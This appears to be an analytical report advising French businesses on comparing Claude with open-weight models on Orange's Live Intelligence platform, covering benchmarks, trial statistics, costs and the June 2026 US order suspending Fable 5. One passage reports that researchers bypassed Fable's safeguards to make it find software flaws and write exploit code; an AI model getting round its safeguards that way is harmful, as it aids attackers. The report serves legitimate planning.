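The scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, the Japanese edition of its open-weight comparison. The last column gives the memory needed if the host stores each weight in 4 bits, using the same calculation as for gpt-oss earlier. The calculation leaves out working space, so a real service would need more.

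| Model | Index score | Number of weights | 80 GB processors needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | Not published | Orange can't host it |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 46 | 2.8 trillion | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | 552 billion | 4 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 1.1 trillion | 7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 20 | 27 billion | 1 |

A host with enough hardware could offer Kimi's level of performance today, but Orange's line-up doesn't include Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, or DeepSeek. Mistral is in the line-up, but its newest large model trails Fable by 39 points.

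Alibaba also has a much larger open version of Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights. Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich großer KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (>150B)* rates it on a different scale, where it ties with Ling 3.1 Flash. Ling scores 30 on the Intelligence Index, so the large Qwen would probably score about 30 too.

The open-weight comparison lists a dozen models, none from OpenAI or Google. An Nvidia model about the same size as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 14, and gpt-oss-120b, which is older, probably does no better. Orange may also be running older versions than the ones in the table.

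The Claude in Open Mode may not be Fable either, since Orange's February list named the cheaper Claude Sonnet. Scores also depend heavily on the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis gives Claude Opus 5.5, the model below Fable, a score of 58 at the highest setting and 35 at the lowest. At the lowest setting, its lead over Mistral Large 4 would shrink from 32 points to 9.

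Some testers measure the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Orange's customers could be further behind, since gpt-oss was already 15 months old when Protected Mode launched.

The gap also depends on the tests. In October, Artificial Analysis added two tests to its index and upgraded three others, and the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. The newsletter Interconnects had already suggested that an earlier version of the index made open models look too close to the frontier. It cited complaints that Alibaba had tuned Qwen 3.5 to do well on known tests.

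Tuning can't fully explain the gap, because the gap was widest on two tests whose questions aren't private, one of very hard academic questions and the other of scientific research tasks. The open models seem to be weaker at difficult science and reasoning, skills a purchasing department may rarely need.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about open models, writing in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic its revenue. This is compatible with a large gap on the index, since a model can be well behind the best one and still be good enough for a particular job.

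### Coding, agent work and factual reliability

**Coding.** In FrontierCode 2.0, a model changes the code of real open-source projects, and the grading reflects whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on the 132 tasks. The top-scoring open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, a gap that a software team would notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 49% for Fable. That is the developer's own figure, but Anthropic's results for Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are within a point of those from Artificial Analysis, so the Fable score is probably comparable.

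**Agent work.** Open-weight and closed models score much closer together here. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks in which an agent operates business software, and a task earns no credit if the agent breaks a rule. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the open-weight GLM-5.3 at 62% and the leader, GPT-6 Astra, at 69%. By late October, a closed Google model had reached 78%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents work through a computer's command line, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in the October results.

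AA-Briefcase is the test closest to long office projects. Its tasks belong to projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of files. Graders check the results against a list of requirements and also compare them in pairs, which produces an Elo rating like those in chess. Anthropic reports ratings of 1785 for Fable and 1800 for Opus, which means Opus would win about 52% of direct comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which is cheaper still, led this test in October. A company that loses access to Sonnet may therefore lose as much in office work as one that loses Fable.

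**Factual reliability.** AA-Omniscience tests models on 3,000 factual questions without letting them look anything up. Artificial Analysis awards points for correct answers, deducts points for wrong ones and doesn't penalise refusals to answer. The hallucination rate is how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

Suppose one model answers 55 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 60% of the rest instead of declining, which makes 27 false statements. Another answers only 40 correctly but gives wrong answers to 25% of the rest, which makes 15. The second may be the safer assistant for a lawyer who can't check everything, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

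Open-weight models aren't always worse at this. In April, Artificial Analysis found that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro had the third-lowest hallucination rate of the models it tested, at 25%. GPT-6 Astra, which is much stronger overall, had a rate of 51% in September. These results don't apply to Mistral or Qwen, but they show that a company can't infer a model's reliability from its overall score.

### Why the scores may not predict results on French documents

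*Intelligence Benchmarking* explains that the index is mainly in English and that Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately. A model that writes fluent French may still misread a French business convention.

For example, the payment term "45 jours fin de mois" can mean the end of the month that falls 45 days after the invoice date, or 45 days after the end of the invoice month. An invoice dated 10 March would be due on 30 April under the first reading and 15 May under the second. The right answer depends on the contract or the company's habits, and an English test of general knowledge won't show which model gets it right.

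A low public score can also make a model look less useful than it is. GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, resembles contract review more than most of the index. In September, the best score was only 33%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and each task has about 13. If its errors were independent, a model that met each requirement 92% of the time would meet all 13 in about a third of tasks. An employee might find most of the failed answers useful after a small correction.

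Orange's platform also changes the results, because it adds its own instructions, decides which passages of a document the model receives, and may set a lower effort level than the testers did. Anthropic's safeguards flag some questions about biology and cybersecurity, and many of these go to weaker Claude models, so a pharmaceutical company could pay for Fable and often get an answer from Opus.

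### A paired trial

In a paired trial, the company collects real requests in the same proportions as staff make them, runs each one in both modes, and has reviewers accept or reject the answers without knowing which model wrote them. The reviewers need a rule before they start, such as accepting an answer only if an employee could use it after at most two minutes of corrections.

The trial sends every document to both Open Mode and Protected Mode, so a company considering Protected Mode because its contracts are confidential can use those contracts only if it first removes the confidential details. It should keep the length, layout and awkward clauses, or the tasks will be easier than the real work.

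The following numbers are invented. Reviewers judge 200 tasks and accept Claude's answer on 164 and the Protected Mode model's answer on 146.

| | Protected Mode answer accepted | Protected Mode answer rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude's answer accepted** | 134 | 30 | 164 |
| **Claude's answer rejected** | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| **Total** | 146 | 54 | 200 |

Only the 42 tasks on which the models got different verdicts tell them apart. Claude won 30 of these and the other model 12, so the gap is

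(30 − 12) ÷ 200 = 9 percentage points.

Another 200 tasks would give a slightly different result. The standard error estimates how much the gap would vary from one such sample to another:

√(30 + 12 − (30 − 12)² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = √40.38 ÷ 200 ≈ 3.2 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, about 6.2 points, so it runs from about 3 to 15 points. Claude is very probably better at this company's work, but the interval is too wide to show whether it is slightly better or a lot better.

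Giving both models the same tasks makes the result more precise. If the company had given each model a different set of 200 tasks and got these acceptance rates, the interval would run from about 1 to 17, because one model might have received easier documents.

The gap may still differ between kinds of work, which an average doesn't show. Suppose half of the 200 tasks were short summaries and half were comparisons of two contracts. On the summaries, each model won 8 tasks that the other lost, so there was no gap. On the comparisons, Claude won 22 and lost 4, a gap of 18 points with an interval of about 9 to 27. The company would then have a reason to want Claude for comparisons but not for summaries. It should choose the groups before the trial, because anyone who divides 200 tasks in enough ways will find a large gap somewhere by chance.

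Measuring smaller gaps takes far more tasks: about 900 for an interval of 3 points either way, if the results are similar. Even the 200-task trial produces 400 answers. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 33 hours and cost about 1,300 euros at 40 euros an hour. A company with little work for the models could start with 50 tasks and stop if the answers look equally good.

### What nine points are worth

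Suppose an employee spends 15 minutes correcting each rejected answer. At 40 euros an hour, each rejection costs 10 euros, so nine more rejections per 100 tasks cost 90 euros. With the interval of 3 to 15 points, that cost could be anywhere from about 30 to 150 euros.

A team with 20 such tasks a month would lose 18 euros, less than it would cost in staff time to discuss the gap. A company with 5,000 would lose 4,500 euros a month and should take the gap seriously.

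Errors that nobody notices can matter more than either figure. Suppose the weaker model misses an automatic renewal clause in one more contract out of every 200, and each miss commits the company to another year at 20,000 euros. The expected loss is 100 euros per contract, over a hundred times the 90 cents from rejected answers. To catch such errors in the trial, a lawyer has to list the important clauses in each contract before anyone sees the models' answers. Otherwise, reviewers may accept a well-written summary that omits one.

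### What Orange charges

Constantin reports that a Live Intelligence Portal licence includes Protected Mode. Orange Business doesn't list the licence price on its product page, so a company needs a quote.

The March service description from Orange Business sets out the other terms, which may have changed since:

- A customer must take at least 10 licences, for up to 12 months at first.
- The contract then renews for a year at a time, up to three times, unless one side gives 90 days' notice.
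- A customer can leave during the first three months but must pay for each month it has begun. This is a good period for the trial.
- The licences include an average of 3,000 usage units per employee per month in the part of the platform that resembles Open Mode. Administrators can give heavy users more and occasional users less.

At February's rates, 3,000 units would cover roughly 2,300 short questions to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Long documents and expensive models use up the credit much faster. Until the credit runs out, an employee who picks Claude adds nothing to the bill. After that, the company must buy more units, so it should ask Orange how many each Claude model uses and what an extra block costs.

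The Sovereign Space, the earlier French-hosted option, limited a customer's users, combined, to 2.5% of their monthly requests during peak hours. A company with 20,000 requests a month could have sent only 500 of them at those times. If Protected Mode has a similar limit, employees might find it unavailable on a busy morning and turn to Open Mode.

Orange Business charges extra for additional storage and for coaching packages, which it invoices even if the customer doesn't use them.

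### What Claude costs

Developers usually charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic charges 8 dollars per million tokens that Fable 5.2 reads and 40 dollars per million that it writes, including its reasoning. Orange's customers pay Orange rather than Anthropic, but these prices indicate how much Orange has to recover from them.

A 20-page contract is about 13,000 tokens, which cost 11 cents to read. Having Fable write 4,000 tokens of reasoning and summary adds 16 cents, for a total of 27 cents. Follow-up questions need not add much, because Anthropic charges only 20 cents per million tokens to read text it has recently stored. At that rate, reading the contract three more times costs less than a cent instead of 32 cents.

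A company can use the trial's results to calculate the full cost of getting an acceptable answer from each model, here using invented prices of 30 cents per task for Claude and 5 cents for the Protected Mode model.

| Cost per task, in euros | Claude | Protected Mode model |
|---|---|---|
| Charge for the model | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Staff time on rejected answers (18% and 27%, at 10 euros each) | 1.80 | 2.70 |
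| **Cost per accepted answer** | **2.10** | **2.75** |

Claude is cheaper overall here, even though its charge is six times as high. It would stay cheaper until its charge per task reached 90 cents more than the other model's.

On long agent tasks, a stronger model can cost more than it saves. At its highest setting, Fable costs an average of $26.54 per task on the Intelligence Index and takes 44 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis. If a failed task cost an employee half a day, or 160 euros, a nine-point advantage would be worth 14.40 euros per task, less than Fable's charge. Opus 5.5 costs about $10 per task at its highest setting and might be worth it. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday work.

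Price per token is a poor guide to these costs. Fable 5.2 is 20% cheaper per token than Fable 5.1, but its average task on the index costs twice as much. A company should therefore measure how many tokens its own tasks use during the trial.

Anthropic by default requires 30 days of data retention for safety monitoring on its Fable models, although eligible customers can get an exemption. If Open Mode does offer Fable, Orange would need that exemption to keep its promise of Zero Data Retention.

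The number of users helps explain why Orange rations Claude among its own employees. In July, Fierce Network reported that about 60,000 of them used Live Intelligence each month. If each had Fable summarise one 20-page contract every working day, it would cost around $320,000 a month at Anthropic's current prices. For a customer with 50 users, it would cost about $270. A small company therefore has less reason to ration Claude for simple tasks, but it might still limit expensive agents to the teams whose trial results justify the cost.

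## What happens when a model is withdrawn or replaced

A company that relies on one model can lose it at short notice. Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 overnight in June 2026, after an order from the US government. Such an order would disrupt Protected Mode less than Open Mode because Orange holds the weights, but Orange still depends on developers for newer models. A more ordinary problem arises when Orange replaces a model and an agent built on the old one starts making different mistakes. Companies can prepare for both problems in much the same way.

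### The US order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

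The order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time, or 11:21 pm on a Friday in France, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. A French company with an agent running on Fable might not have noticed the failure until Monday.

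The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers got the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could do the same, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it had outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, as saying that almost nobody in cybersecurity saw a factual basis for the order.

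On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected US organisations, but Fable remained unavailable. The same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to only about 20 customers approved by the government. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and didn't want such approval to become normal practice.

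The government lifted its order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable on its own services the next day, 19 days after turning it off. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore it there as quickly as possible. Such a delay could also have affected Open Mode, where Google has hosted Claude. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI began opening GPT-5.6 Sol to the public on 9 July.

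Fable returned with a stricter filter, which blocked more harmless coding requests and sent them to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic later made Opus 5 the substitute for blocked biology requests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. A coding agent that passed its tests on 11 June could therefore have behaved differently in July, even though the model's name hadn't changed.

The US government could issue another order like the one restricting Anthropic's Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government's role in approving new models was still unsettled when that order was lifted.

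### Whether having several models helps

Garnier, the Orange Business executive, told Fierce Network that the episode had made Live Intelligence more valuable, because companies realised they might need to switch models quickly. He was promoting his own product, but the point is sensible. If Claude stops working, a Live Intelligence customer can switch to another developer's model without negotiating a new contract.

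June wasn't a hard test of this, though, because Fable had been out for only three days. Few companies can have depended on it, and they could go back to Opus 4.8. An order covering every Claude model would do much more damage. Three of the four developers in Open Mode are also American, and in the last days of June the US government was restricting new models from two of them at once.

### How each mode would stand up to such an order

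If the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users again, Claude could disappear from Open Mode within hours. OpenAI couldn't turn off a model that Orange runs from its own copy of the weights, even if it received the same order.

The US government could try to restrict Orange's use of the weights directly through export controls, which are a different power from the CLOUD Act, a law about handing over data. US export controls can apply to American technology abroad, but they generally exempt technology that anyone can already obtain. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the most powerful closed weights and exempted published ones, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply. A future administration could remove the exemption for publicly available technology, and Orange, which has customers in the US, would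 probably obey.

Orange's right to keep running a model also depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, which covers gpt-oss and the open Qwen3 models, is irrevocable. Google can end the Gemma 3 licence if a host breaks its terms. If LightOn supplies its model under a private contract, Orange may have to stop using it when the contract ends.

| Event | Claude in Open Mode | An open-weight model in Protected Mode |
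|---|---|---|
| The US bars foreigners from a developer's models | Stops, perhaps within hours | Keeps running, but new versions may not arrive |
| China restricts exports of large models | No direct effect | A Qwen model already in France keeps running, but its successor may not arrive |
| The developer keeps its next model closed | No change, since Claude is already closed | Orange keeps the old model or changes developer |
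| The US restricts processor sales to France | Little immediate effect, since Google has run Claude elsewhere | Orange can't easily replace or add processors |
| Orange removes the model | Stops on Orange's chosen date | Stops on Orange's chosen date |

The processor risk applies to French models too, because Orange's processors come from Nvidia, an American company. *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* notes that earlier US export controls focused largely on chips and computing equipment. France has not been a main target, and processors already in Orange's data centres would keep working, so a chip restriction is less likely than a cut-off of Claude and would affect Orange more slowly.

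A model is more certain to become outdated than to be withdrawn. Orange can update the software around a model and retrain the model for particular tasks, but it can't turn gpt-oss into OpenAI's next model.

### Whether developers are publishing less

Alibaba has recently become less open with its best models. On 16 November 2026, the day before Orange launched Protected Mode, it released Qwen4-Max without open weights. This is more of a return to an old policy, since Alibaba also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025, although *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) presents it as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba had published the weights of the largest Qwen3.8 model in between, so customers who expected the same for Qwen4 will be disappointed.

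Alibaba may also start charging hosts. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported in August that the company planned to take a share of the revenue that large commercial users earn from its next open-weight model. Companies can generally run most of Alibaba's open models in their own data centres without paying it. It is unclear whether Alibaba went ahead with the plan, or whether Orange would count as a large user. Alibaba couldn't impose the charge on Qwen3 models that it has already published under Apache 2.0.

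Alibaba has a good commercial reason to keep publishing some models, because developers who build on Qwen may later pay for its cloud. Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, cites Hugging Face figures showing over 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models. Zhang's newspaper, the *Global Times*, belongs to the Chinese state, but Hugging Face is an American company.

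OpenAI and Google show no clear sign of having narrowed their open releases. But OpenAI rarely makes them, and its latest general-purpose ones may still be the gpt-oss models from August 2025.

### What China's draft rules would change

The Chinese government could also limit what Alibaba publishes. It talked to Alibaba, the TikTok owner ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai about curbing foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). On 16 October, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, with public comments open until 15 November.

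Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, sets out the details, which come from a social media account linked to Chinese state television. A large model would fall under the controls if it met any of these conditions:

- its training took more than 10²⁶ calculations
- it has more than 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

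The developer would then have to register before exporting the model. China would also restrict models of any size trained on what it classes as "important data", and ban exports of models trained on "core data".

The largest Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion weights, so a successor of that size would need registration. A 27-billion-weight Qwen is far below the size limit but could still fall under the controls, mainly because of its training data. Registration doesn't amount to a ban, as the same account announced that two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had already registered and obtained permission to publish and license their models abroad.

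China's draft rules cover models that companies deploy abroad but exclude those that foreign customers reach over a network, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains. In June, the US instead cut off network access to closed models and left published weights alone. Protected Mode is therefore well placed against another American order like the one in June, but exposed to the Chinese rules whenever Orange wants a newer Qwen. Alibaba could still sell French companies access to Qwen4-Max on its own servers, but Protected Mode customers want to avoid that arrangement.

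### When Orange replaces a model

Most changes will have nothing to do with governments. Constantin reported that Orange updates the line-up regularly, and two models can respond differently to the same instructions. One might return only a team's name while the other adds a polite sentence, which can break a program that expects only the name. Other differences are harder to notice because the agent keeps running.

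Suppose a company uses an agent to read 5,000 internal requests a month and send each to one of four teams. Orange announces a replacement for the agent's model, so the company takes 500 saved requests whose correct team it already knows and runs them through both the old and new models. These figures are invented.

| Right team | Requests | Errors before the switch | Errors after the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
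| IT support | 250 | 15 (6.0%) | 5 (2.0%) |
| Human resources | 120 | 6 (5.0%) | 4 (3.3%) |
| Purchasing | 90 | 5 (5.6%) | 4 (4.4%) |
| Security | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 7 (17.5%) |
| **Total** | **500** | **27 (5.4%)** | **20 (4.0%)** |

The new model makes fewer errors overall, so a company that checked only the total would approve it. But the new model would misdirect about 70 security reports a month instead of 10. These errors are more serious than a misdirected printer request, which wastes a few minutes, because a misdirected report of a stolen password can give an attacker another day in the company's systems.

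Suppose the new model repeats the old model's one security error and adds six. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the two models were equally good at these reports, each of the six disagreements would be equally likely to favour either one, and the probability that all six favoured the old model would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64.

The company reads the seven errors and finds that the new model treats "I clicked a strange link and my laptop is slow" as a computer fault. It adds a rule that any mention of a suspicious link goes to security, then runs all 500 requests again. Security errors fall to 2 and IT errors rise to 8, for a total of 18. That is probably a good trade, but the company wrote the rule to fit these requests, so it should test the rule on new ones before switching models.

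An agent with an error rate near 4% still needs people who can correct its mistakes. Miguel Alvarez, chief data and AI officer at Orange Business, told RCR Wireless that even 99 right answers out of 100 aren't enough for a telecoms company. So its staff stay involved whenever AI proposes changes to a network's configuration.

### How to prepare for a switch

The company should write down the exact model version, the date, the agent's instructions, its connectors and any filters. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide to the June order, also recommends checking for aliases and automatic fallbacks, and recording when a model stopped and what replaced it. An alias is a name, such as "latest", that a supplier can point to a new version without notice. The company should ask Orange whether the model names in its menus are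 aliases.

The company should keep a fixed set of test tasks, such as the 500 requests above. For other uses, it can take tasks from the paired trial used to compare Claude with a Protected Mode model. It should run the current model on the test twice, because a model doesn't always give the same answer. If eight answers change between those runs, eight changes from a new model are little evidence that the new model behaves differently. Rare but serious cases, like security reports, should make up a larger share of the test than of the real work, and the company should calculate a separate error rate for each group.

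An administrator could rehearse the switch twice a year by turning off the main model for a morning and timing how long the team takes to get the agent working on another one. A team that plans to move between Open Mode and Protected Mode must build the second agent in advance. A rehearsal will quickly reveal a missing connector or an employee without access.

Customers should agree a notice period with Orange for model removals. Orange can't promise a warning before a government order, but it can for its own changes. In March, customers had to give 90 days' notice to stop a yearly renewal. If Orange announced a removal 30 days before the renewal date, they would find out too late to stop the renewal. Customers should ask for more than 90 days' notice, or for the right to end the contract if Orange removes a model they have named as essential. They should also ask for a month with both the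 old and new models available. Orange could grant this fairly easily for a model under Apache 2.0, although every old model it keeps takes up processors that a newer one could use.

**Each critical use needs a named fallback.** For Fable in Open Mode, an older Claude model is the easiest substitute and would have been enough in June. A model from another developer is safer in case of a wider order. If the data must stay in France, the fallback must also be in Protected Mode, however good the Open Mode models are. A company that uses Qwen or gpt-oss there could choose Mistral, whose new releases are less directly exposed to American and Chinese export orders because it is based in France. Telecompaper describes Mistral Large 4 as a general-purpose model for critical business work, but the customer would need to confirm that Orange offers it.

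Changing models won't help if Live Intelligence itself stops working. For a simple task, the company could keep a small model on its own hardware. The smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 GB of memory and can run on a laptop (Jackson, 2025, *OpenAI Launches GPT-OSS, Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019*). Sorting requests by hand may be an even simpler fallback. The sorting agent handles about 230 requests per working day, which one employee could sort in about two hours at 30 seconds each.
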